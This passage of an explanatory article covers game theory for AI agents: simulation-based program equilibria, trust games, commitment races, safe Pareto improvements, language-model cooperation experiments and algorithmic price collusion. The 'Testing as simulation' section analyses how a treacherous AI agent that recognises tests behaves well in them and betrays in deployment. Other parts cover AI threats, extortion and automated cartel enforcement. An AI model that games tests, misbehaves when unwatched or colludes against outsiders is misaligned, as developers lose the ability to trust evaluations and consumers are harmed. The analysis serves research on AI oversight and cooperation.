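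When two copies meet, each run has a chance *e* of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 1/*e* runs on average, or ten if *e* is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it does the same, and so on up to the real game. The two copies therefore always cooperate.

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The bottom of the chain corresponds to the first round. He shows that other strategies for repeated games can become programs for a single game in the same way.

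Grounded FairBot pays a small price for its extra line. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates with probability *e* and gets 0, while the defector gets 5. The defector's expected payoff is

5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*,

which is less than 3 as long as *e* is below 1/2. But a program that defects only some of the time is a stronger temptation. Suppose the opponent defects with probability *x* whenever it runs. The simulated run and the real run are separate draws, so grounded FairBot defects with probability (1 − *e*)*x*, whatever the opponent does in the real game. The opponent's expected payoff is then

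3 + (3*e* − 1)*x* − (1 − *e*)*x*².

For small *x*, the last term is negligible, so defecting gains the program 2*x* and loses it 3(1 − *e*)*x* through grounded FairBot's retaliation. Occasional defection therefore raises the program's payoff if *e* is above 1/3, so two copies form an equilibrium only if *e* is at most 1/3. At *e* = 0.4, for example, a program that always defects gets 2.6, but one that defects one time in six gets about 3.02.

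The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a lone defector a payoff of 4 instead of 5, which makes cooperation an equilibrium for any *e* up to 2/3. Neither limit is much of an obstacle, since a program's author can make *e* as small as they like if they have enough computing power to run the longer chains.

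The same note shows that grounded FairBot and DUPOC, which cooperates only on proof, cooperate with each other. It is easy to prove that grounded FairBot cooperates if DUPOC does, because it copies DUPOC whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, and Löb's theorem does the rest. PrudentBot is harder to satisfy. It wants proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector, and grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − *e*. The two cooperate if PrudentBot's author accepts that probability instead of certainty. So two authors don't have to agree on a method, let alone on a text, as long as neither uses CliqueBot. (Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length here.)

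### Three or more players

Grounded FairBot does not extend easily to larger groups. With three players, each program would have to run two others, each of which would run two more. Cooper and colleagues show that if *e* is below 1/2, the process may never end. At *e* = 0.1 it finishes at most one time in nine.

A program could pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one. This works if defecting punishes everybody, but not if the program has to punish a particular player, because it cannot determine who defected first. For example, player 2 may have defected in the simulation only to punish player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

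Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program first reads from the sequence how many levels of simulation to run. It then runs all the programs, itself included, with the start of the sequence cut off, which places them at lower levels. Every simulation has fewer levels below it than the one that started it, so the process ends. Many of the runs are duplicates, and a program that stores its results finishes in finite time on average.

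If the players share random numbers, simulation can support any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Tennenholtz proved one for programs that compare texts, as CliqueBot does. Simulation with shared random numbers can support almost the same range of outcomes, without the brittleness of comparing texts.

Players that simulate one another can sustain fewer outcomes without shared random numbers. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14 and leave a cooperating pirate with nothing. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. So the threat of lawyers deters a defector only if both other pirates notice the defection in the same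 game.

When the programs draw their random numbers separately, one may detect a defection that another misses. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can then keep all three pirates cooperating. A program can only observe what the others do when they run fewer levels of simulation than it does. Let n be the largest number such that pirate 1's program runs n or more levels at least three quarters of the time, and suppose it defects whenever it does so. To deter this, pirate 2's program must run more than n levels at least three quarters of the time. But pirate 2's program could then defect in those cases, and to deter that, pirate 1's program would have to run still more levels at least three quarters of the time. This contradicts the definition of n.

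The full range of outcomes is possible again, even with separate random numbers, if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The off-switch game had a similar condition, under which a group is safe if all its members are safe.

### A trust game in which one side can simulate

Often only one side can simulate the other. A customer may be able to test a company's AI agent, while the company cannot run a copy of the customer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this case using the example of a client deciding whether to let a company's agent manage $100,000 in savings. The company may have programmed the agent to steal the money. The table uses simpler numbers, with the client's payoff first and *c* as the cost of simulating.

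| | Agent honours trust | Agent betrays trust |
|---|---|---|
| Client walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Client trusts | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Client simulates first | 1 − *c*, 1 | −*c*, 0 |

Without the last row, the company gains by betraying the client whenever the client trusts it. The client expects this and walks away, so both get 0 when they could have had 1 each. In the last row, the client runs the agent to learn what it will do, and trusts it only if it will honour that trust.

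If simulation costs anything, it is not an equilibrium for the client always to simulate and the agent always to honour, because the client could save *c* by trusting blindly. But if the client always trusted blindly, the company would go back to betrayal. In an equilibrium with trust, both sides must therefore be unpredictable.

Let *b* be the probability of betrayal. The client's expected payoff is (1 − *b*) − 2*b* = 1 − 3*b* from blind trust and 1 − *b* − *c* from simulating. The client is willing to mix the two only if these payoffs are equal, which requires *b* = *c*/2. The company gets 1 if its agent honours the client's trust. If the agent betrays, the company gets 2 when the client trusts blindly and 0 when the client simulates. Honouring and betraying therefore have the same expected payoff for the company if the client simulates half the time. At *c* = 0.1, the agent betrays 5%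 of the time, and the expected payoffs are 0.85 for the client and 1 for the company.

In general, the client's expected payoff is 1 − 3*c*/2, so simulation is worthwhile if *c* is below 2/3. The original story uses different payoffs and a simulation cost of $7,000. There, the agent betrays 7% of the time and the client simulates five times out of six. On average, the client gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

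As simulation gets cheaper, the company betrays less often, but the client simulates no more often than before. The client simulates just often enough to keep the company indifferent between honouring and betraying, and the company doesn't pay for the simulation. The client would do even better by committing to simulate slightly more than half the time, because the company would then always honour and the client would get almost 1 − *c*/2.

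If simulation is free (*c* = 0), the client loses nothing by simulating every time, so there are equilibria in which the agent never betrays and the client simulates anywhere from half the time to always. With any positive cost, however small, the only one of these simulation rates that survives in equilibrium is one half. The client can also still walk away in equilibrium, even at a cost of 0. A client that expects certain betrayal learns nothing from simulating, and if the client never simulates, the company has no reason to change the agent. Kovařík and colleagues show that this bad equilibrium disappears only if somebody pays the client to simulate. Simulating is then the client's best choice whatever the company does, and the company's best reply is to honour.

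### When the agent can toss a coin

We have assumed so far that a simulation reveals exactly what the agent will do. But if the agent chooses using a random number that the client cannot predict, the client learns only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can remove all the benefit of simulation.

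Suppose the company submits an agent that always honours. If the company replaced it with one that betrays 1% of the time, a client who simulated the new agent would still trust it, since the client's expected payoff is 0.97. The company can keep raising the betrayal rate *b* until the client's expected payoff, 1 − 3*b*, reaches 0 at *b* = 1/3. An agent that betrays a third of the time earns the company 4/3 instead of 1 from a client who simulates, and also earns more than an honest agent from a client who trusts blindly.

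At that point the client does equally well by trusting the company or walking away. Simulating would only reveal this and reduce the client's payoff by *c*, so the client stops simulating. The company then has no reason to honour the client's trust, and in the only equilibrium the client walks away. The ability to randomise also hurts the company, whose payoff would have been 1 without it. The company would gain by giving up its random numbers if it could prove to the client that it had done so.

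Simulation becomes useful again if the client can trust the agent partially. In an example from the same study, full trust earns each side $20,000 if the agent honours it and costs the client $100,000 if the agent betrays it. The client can also use a safer bank, which earns each side only $10,000 but limits the client's loss to $25,000. The agent cannot tell which arrangement it is working under. If it betrays more than about 12% of the time, a client who simulates it switches from full to partial trust, which costs the company money. The company therefore stops at about 12%, where the client still expects a profit of about $5,900 before the cost of simulating.

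In the resulting equilibrium, the company mostly submits this agent but sometimes submits one that always betrays. The client sometimes simulates and otherwise relies on partial trust. If simulating costs 2, the company submits the treacherous agent 8% of the time, and both sides still make a profit. Partial trust has to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust.

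### Games where simulation helps, harms or does nothing

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if simulation reveals the simulated player's actual move and takes few enough resources, it helps both players in all trust games where both would do better if the simulated player could bind itself to an action. In other games, the effects vary.

If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only favour the simulator. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the other's move wins every time. If the simulation reveals only the probability of each move, the other player can choose among the three at random with equal probability and lose nothing by being simulated.

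Simulation can also leave the simulator worse off. In one of the examples, the simulated player has an action that is worse for it whatever the simulator does, so without simulation it never takes that action. If it knows that the simulator will simulate it and respond, the action becomes attractive, because the simulator's best response suits the simulated player. Simulation therefore gives that player the advantage of moving first. Its payoff rises from 1 to 2, and the simulator's falls from 2 to 1. This can happen even if simulation is free and optional.

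Simulation hurts both players when cooperation depends on a secret. For example, two people could build a successful business together, but one would need a password to protect their share of the profits. If the other can simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the first refuses to join. Simulation that reveals only probabilities is better here than simulation that reveals the actual choice, because a randomly generated password stays secret. Kovařík and colleagues therefore find that neither kind is better in general.

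They also find that simulation that reveals only the probabilities of a player's moves never helps both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. It can help if the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other, for example when they must settle on one of two joint projects and each leaves the simulator open to betrayal. There is probably no fast general way to tell which games it helps in, because the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe can't be solved efficiently. For simulation that reveals the actual move, Kovařík and colleagues give a fast method, but it works only if simulation uses few resources and the payoffs contain no ties or similar coincidences.

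### Simulations within simulations

Two agents could also watch a simulation of their interaction before they act. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that takes both agents' code, runs the agents against each other and shows them the result.

A single simulation of this kind doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that has just watched a simulation knows it is in the real game. Nobody will react to what it does next, so it defects.

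The device works if each simulated pair also watches a simulation before acting, as does the pair in that simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device runs no simulation and the pair must act without one. Every pair sees the results of all the levels below it, but no pair can tell whether there is another level above.

Suppose both agents follow the harsh rule from repeated games and cooperate unless somebody has defected at a lower level. Let *p* be the probability that the device runs one more simulation. An agent that has seen only cooperation is in the real game with probability 1 − *p*, where it gains 2 by defecting. With probability *p* it is in a simulation, where defecting makes every level above defect and lowers the real payoff from 3 to 1. The agents care only about the real payoff, so cooperation holds if 2*p* ≥ 2(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 1/2.

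This is the same threshold that the discount factor *d* had to meet in the repeated game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the chain of simulations is equivalent to the repeated game, for any underlying game and any number of players. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should estimate the chance that it is in a simulation, but the main methods agree here. This is because an agent knows how many levels lie below it by the time it acts, and only one pair in the chain has seen that number.

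The device also has the weaknesses of repeated games. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. One agent can extort the other, for instance by insisting on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of levels is divisible by ten. If the players know the maximum number of levels, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma breaks down, just as it does when they know which round is the last. Kovařík and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if all the players gain from it, since each would have to hand their decision to an agent that the device can run. That protects the players, but outsiders could still be harmed, for example if two sellers agreed to use the device to keep prices high.

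Such a device can be built for simple agents. In one proposal, two donors each want to give more to a charity if the other does. Each sends a trusted third party a program that reads the results of the simulations below it and outputs an amount to give. The programs have no contact with the outside world, so they cannot tell a simulated donation from the real one. If they had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing copy of the banks' systems. Kovařík and colleagues find it plausible that building the device becomes sharply harder as agents interact more with the world.

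### Testing as simulation

A developer that tests a model before release is in the client's position. Releasing the model corresponds to trusting, withholding it to walking away, and testing it to running a simulation that takes resources. Testing can help in two ways, which Chen and colleagues (2024) call screening and disciplining, according to Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues. Screening reveals what kind of agent the developer has, and disciplining gives the agent a reason to behave well.

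Both require that the agent be unable to tell the test from the real case, or unable to act on the difference. The same condition applied to test questions between programs. An agent that can always tell the difference and act on it can deviate without being detected. The developer is then back in the trust game without the last row, except that it has spent resources on the test and may believe the result.

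Suppose the developer always runs one test, and a treacherous agent recognises it with probability *r* and behaves well if it does. With the payoffs of the trust game, a treacherous agent earns 2*r* on average and an honest one earns 1, so the test deters betrayal only if *r* is at most 1/2. If *r* is 0.9, the developer needs seven independent tests to bring the agent's chance of passing them all below one half. Real tests are seldom independent, because an agent that recognises one will probably recognise others like it. Running seven similar tests may therefore deter betrayal little more than running one.

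Randomness also makes an agent hard to test, because a tester sees only a sample of its behaviour, whereas the client in the coin-tossing game learns the agent's exact probabilities. An agent that misbehaves once in a thousand runs will pass a hundred test runs without a fault about 90% of the time, even if it doesn't know it is being tested.

The agent that the developer tests must also be the one that people use. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that a company could hand over false source code or change the code after sharing it. An honest developer can also create a mismatch by updating a model after testing it or giving it tools that it lacked during the tests.

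## Binding commitments, conditional contracts and threats

Programs that read or simulate each other can cooperate because their authors are committed to running them, but a player can also use commitment to gain at the other's expense. The standard example is chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can yield by swerving or drive straight on.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 stands firm |
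|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1 stands firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best choice depends on what the opponent does. A player does better by standing firm if the opponent yields (5 instead of 3) and by yielding if the opponent stands firm (1 instead of 0). The game therefore has two equilibria without randomised choices, and each player prefers a different one.

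### The advantage of committing first

If player 1 commits to standing firm and player 2 learns of it before choosing, player 2 will yield, so player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 1. A driver could commit this way by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in plain view. Player 1 gains by giving up an option. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining in 1956, according to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021).

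This kind of commitment doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who commits to cooperating gets 0 because the opponent defects. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls it unilateral and unconditional, and suggests it may be the easiest kind to make. An agent only needs some way to change its own options or incentives.

Now suppose both players must choose without seeing the other's choice. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent stands firm. Yielding gives an expected payoff of *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*, and standing firm gives 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 5*p*. A player is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires *p* = 2/3. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each therefore stands firm with probability 2/3. They crash in 4/9 of cases, and each has an expected payoff of 3 − 4/3 = 5/3. This is better than the 1 a player gets by yielding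 to a committed opponent, but much worse than the 3 each would get if both yielded.

### Commitment races

If the first player to commit gets 5 and the other gets 1, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this hurry could lead advanced AI systems into disaster. His argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. An agent that commits early can therefore control what agents that commit later do.

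A player may rush to commit even if a crash is more likely than not. Suppose the player is sure that its opponent will commit to standing firm if the player waits. Waiting is then worth 1. Committing now is worth 5, unless the opponent has already committed and the news hasn't arrived, in which case they crash and the player gets 0. If the probability of a crash is *s*, committing now is better when 5(1 − *s*) is more than 1, or equivalently when *s* is below 4/5.

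The danger comes from the delay between one side making a commitment and the other learning of it. If commitments were visible immediately, one player would win and the other would yield, which is unfair but avoids the crash. Kokotajlo adds that the order of commitments depends on which agent knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own, which need not match the chronological order.

In his example, two AI systems each commit to punishing unfair demands but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose agent 2 can get 10 units as long as agent 1 takes no more than 5, and every further unit for agent 1 reduces agent 2's gain by two. The Nash solution gives agent 1 5 units and agent 2 10,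 while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If agent 1 has committed to the second standard and agent 2 to the first, each will consider the other's demand unfair, and they may end up in a conflict that neither would have chosen.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may not foresee this in time, because the pressure to commit acts on them before they have thought it through. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each benefits from committing before the others do. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he argues that this may not hold for AI systems, because a person can't make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system may only have to change its code. Reputation may also restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. He does not claim that disaster is likely, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

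*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating. The debate remains informal, and its outcome depends on how quickly real agents could verify each other's commitments and how easily they could undo their own.

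### Committing to a rule

A player can also commit to a rule instead of an action. Suppose both players adopt the rule "I yield if your rule matches mine, otherwise I stand firm". The rules match, so both yield and each get 3. If one player switches to any other rule, the opponent stands firm and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair of rules is an equilibrium.

If the opponent has already irrevocably committed to standing firm, following the rule leads to a crash and a payoff of 0, while yielding would bring 1. Like CliqueBot, the rule also fails if two well-meaning players word it slightly differently.

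A milder punishment reduces this risk. Suppose each player stands firm only half the time when the rules don't match. An opponent who always stands firm then gets 2.5 on average, which is less than 3, so the rule still deters. But if two players adopt mild rules that don't match, they crash only a quarter of the time and each expects 2.25 instead of 0. The punishment only has to keep the average payoff from standing firm below 3, and anything harsher makes misunderstandings more damaging. But the punishment deters only an opponent who learns of the rule before committing.

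Rules that refer to the other player's action can be circular. If player 1 will yield exactly when player 2 yields, and player 2 will yield exactly when player 1 stands firm, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If each will yield exactly when the other does, the rules allow both to yield or both to stand firm, and don't determine which happens. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* describes earlier solutions to this problem. Nigel Howard, in 1971, let only one player at a time respond to the other's action. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) used commitment devices that respond to the other player's device, not to the action it leads to.

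### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues used these devices to prove a commitment folk theorem. In a two-player game, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent. Feasible outcomes include lotteries over the cells of the payoff table. The theorem assumes that both players know the payoffs, that the devices are binding, and that each device can respond to the other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that commitment can be voluntary, so each player may also play the original game without a device.

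In chicken, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by yielding. The theorem therefore allows payoffs of 3 each, 5 and 1, or 4 and 2. It also allows a lottery in which the players crash two times in three and otherwise both yield, which gives each player exactly 1.

The theorem leaves the players to agree on an outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why players can fail to agree even when joint commitments are available. The players could toss a coin to decide who yields, which would give each 3 on average. But a player who believes the opponent will yield anyway expects 5 and will refuse the coin toss. Each player also has a reason to claim to believe this even if they don't. This problem is smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, because everybody agrees that the players would otherwise defect.

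### When a player has something to hide

Private information is another obstacle. Suppose player 1 is "tough" with probability 1/5, meaning that a crash is worth 2 to it instead of 0. A tough player does better by standing firm whatever the opponent does. Player 2 cannot tell which type it faces and commits to standing firm. An ordinary player 1 then yields, but a tough one stands firm, so player 2 has an expected payoff of 4 but crashes one time in five.

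Both players would gain if a tough player 1 could prove that it is tough. Player 2 would then yield to it, and they would get 5 and 1 instead of 2 and 0. Claiming to be tough doesn't work, because an ordinary player would make the same claim. Software might prove the claim by revealing its code or records, but the opponent could also use these to work out how to attack it.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let each player's commitment device reveal private information only if the other player's device meets certain conditions. For example, player 1's device might reveal this information only if player 2's device has committed to yield on seeing it and not to use it in any other way. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem giving conditions under which the players can reach an outcome that is efficient given the true facts, meaning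 that no other outcome would be better for both.

This requires information the other side can verify and devices that can respond to one another. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that agents may have to reveal their source code, which may be impractical, and that their commitments may be incompatible.

### Making conflict less harmful

Players who cannot agree on who should yield may still agree to make a crash less harmful. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody is worse off no matter how the players would have played the original game.

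The idea began with "surrogate goals", which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016 and Tobias Baumann first wrote about publicly in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group. An agent adopts a new goal in the hope that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal instead of something it already valued.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a more general theory. In its main example, two countries want the same desert because it contains oil. Each sends a delegate who can demand the desert or refrain, in either case with or without an army.

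| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country is better off with an army than without one, whatever the other country does, so the delegates will use only the first two actions. These actions form a game of chicken in which a clash means war. The countries trust their delegates' judgement but may have no idea how the delegates will play.

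The countries can instead tell both delegates to leave the army at home and to treat a clash without armies as if it were worth −3, although it is really worth 1. The delegates now face the same four pairs of numbers as before, so they should play in the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries' payoffs from every other outcome stay the same.

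For example, in the equilibrium where both delegates behave alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. Each country then expects a payoff of 0.75, which the new instructions raise to 1. The countries do not need to know these numbers, because they gain more if war was more likely than this and lose nothing if it was never going to happen.

Each country's instructions must depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed unconditionally could lose 5 to an invader. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the arrangement can be a program equilibrium, in which each program plays the modified game if the other program is analogous, but otherwise demands the desert with an army. This requires that the original way of playing gives each country at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 0 here.

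The argument also assumes that the delegates ignore any action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Both assumptions are reasonable for ideal players, but a language model might break the second, since it may react to the word "army" as well as to the numbers.

### Improvements with real payoffs

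The delegates in this example must act on payoffs that they know are false. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this with "token games". The players first commit to what they will actually do for each combination of tokens, then choose between the tokens, which have no meaning of their own.

One of their examples has the same payoffs as the game of chicken above, except that a crash costs each player 9. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose to concede, because yielding is always better. But the two players can commit to player 2 conceding and to sharing the payoff of 8.

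| Tokens chosen | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery between crashing and both yielding |
| Only player 1 firm | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Only player 2 firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This keeps every incentive in proportion, so each player should choose between the tokens as they would have chosen between the original actions. The lottery still has to include a real crash with probability 5/12. If the players made that outcome any better than −2, they would change the incentives and might stand firm more often.

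Without the option to concede, rescaling and payments between the players do not help. In the original game of chicken, the payoffs 5 and 1, 3 and 3, and 1 and 5 all add up to 6, the highest possible total, so neither player can improve on any of these outcomes without the other losing. A rescaling that leaves payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 unchanged also leaves the crash at 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The players could agree that if both choose the "firm" token, they will really yield and pay the outsider all 6 units. That outcome still leaves them with 0, so their incentives do not change. The outsider pays them in advance for this chance of winning 6. If the chance is 4/9, it is worth 8/3, or 4/3 to each player, which raises their expected payoff from 5/3 to 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that bets with an outsider create a safe improvement in nearly every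 game in which the players' total payoff can vary. However, the outsider needs to trust that the players have not secretly agreed to avoid the outcome that pays out.

### Objections to safe improvements

An improvement that is safe for a given pair of delegates may affect which delegates the players choose. Once a country knows that a clash will be harmless, it would prefer a delegate who always demands the desert. Its actual payoff from demanding is then 1 if the other side also demands and 2 if the other side refrains, compared with 0 and 1 from refraining. If both countries send such delegates, each gets 1, so the agreement still does no harm. But if one of these delegates later meets a country outside the agreement, there may be a real war. A country may also refuse to sign if it suspects that the agreement has made its opponent more aggressive.

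The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the desert game, they could replace war with a peaceful clash worth 1 to each player, or with an outcome that gives one of them the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise this problem, though failing to agree on every detail may matter less if all the options avoid war.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann raises the problem of private information. The two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive a threat against the surrogate goal is compared with one against the original goal. If the surrogate goal is less attractive to threaten, threats may still target the original.

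In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when players who form expectations about each other would choose to allow renegotiation. Each player's program first works out what it would do by default. If the defaults clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both players. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each can guarantee itself at least what it would get by fully giving in to the other's demand.

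In chicken, this would replace the crash with an outcome worth at least 1 to each player. Offering much more would be risky. If a clash were worth 2, a player facing a firm opponent would get more from clashing than from yielding, so neither player would have a reason to yield.

It is still unclear whether current AI models would recognise opportunities for safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans to test models for behaviour and reasoning that would rule out these improvements.

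### Language models with contracts and mediators

Researchers have begun to test simpler commitments on language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which selfish choices lead to a bad result for everyone: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by undercutting the other's price. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

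When they had no way to commit, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

The researchers then added devices that can support cooperation. One is a contract, under which players pay each other depending on what they do. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

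A mediator is a third party that acts for every player who delegates to it, according to a plan that everybody knows. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.

Each model designed a contract or mediator, all of them voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect only for those that accepted it. In other trials, the same models met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, or played different partners whose past behaviour they could see. The researchers tested every combination of models three times in most set-ups, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

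The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. Higher payoffs generally reflect more cooperation, but they are not cooperation rates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which more successful models became more common.

| Device | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
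|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these devices can support full cooperation, but they also have equilibria in which everybody defects. The differences in results therefore come from how the models used them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator, which is why contracts did better at first. Reputation worked badly partly because models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history.

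Competition between models made cooperation more common when games were repeated or included mediators or contracts, with 90% to 100% of outcomes cooperative by the end. Without any of these mechanisms, competition removed what little cooperation there was. This suggests that designers can get selfish models to cooperate by changing the rules of the game, without making the models kinder.

The proposed arrangements were also fairly good. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. But contracts could divide the gains unevenly. The Gemini version without reasoning earned an average of 1.14 under contracts, more than if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde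 and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to the models that defected.

These were short games with known payoffs, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. More importantly, the experiment's software carried out every contract perfectly. The results show that language models can design and use binding agreements, but not that anything could bind the models outside the laboratory.

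### What could bind an AI agent today?

A language model that writes "I commit to standing firm" has not bound itself to anything. Even if its code is public, the model may choose differently a moment later, and its operator can change its instructions or replace it with another model.

The older ways of making promises credible also have limits. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts don't cover every case and are expensive to enforce, that reputation works only if others can monitor behaviour and the players are patient, and that mediators may pursue their own interests. A legal contract would also bind the company or person operating the agent rather than the agent, though that may be enough if the operator would lose money when the agent broke the promise.

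A deposit is a more direct method. Suppose an agent's owner gives 3 units to a third party, which returns them only if the agent yields in the game of chicken. If the agent stands firm and its opponent yields, the payoff is now 2 instead of 5, so the promise to yield is credible. If the third party returns the money only if the agent stands firm, the same deposit makes a threat credible. On a blockchain, a program called a smart contract can hold the money and pay it out automatically, but only based on data it can read, such as a payment or a recorded bid.

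Some useful commitments may not require inspecting the agent beforehand. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises, where others can verify afterwards whether the promises were kept. Such checks are easier to arrange than full access to a model, but the penalty for breaking a promise must still be large enough to deter a breach.

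All these devices can also enforce a cartel. Suppose two sellers face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high. If they sign a contract under which a seller who undercuts the other pays it 3 units in compensation, undercutting brings 2 instead of 5, and keeping prices high brings 3 whatever the other does. Software that automatically responds to a rival's price cut can also serve as a commitment. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, which makes human cartels harder to sustain, but a program that holds the sellers' deposits and pays out automatically would not need a court.

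## Learning algorithms that set prices in a simulated market

Sellers can end up with software that punishes price cuts even if nobody designed it to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not send messages, had no instructions to collude and started with no knowledge of the market. They learned to keep prices well above the competitive level and to punish each other for price cuts.

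### The pricing game

Two sellers offer similar products and choose their prices at the same time, round after round. Each unit costs 1 to make. A buyer can buy from either seller or buy nothing.

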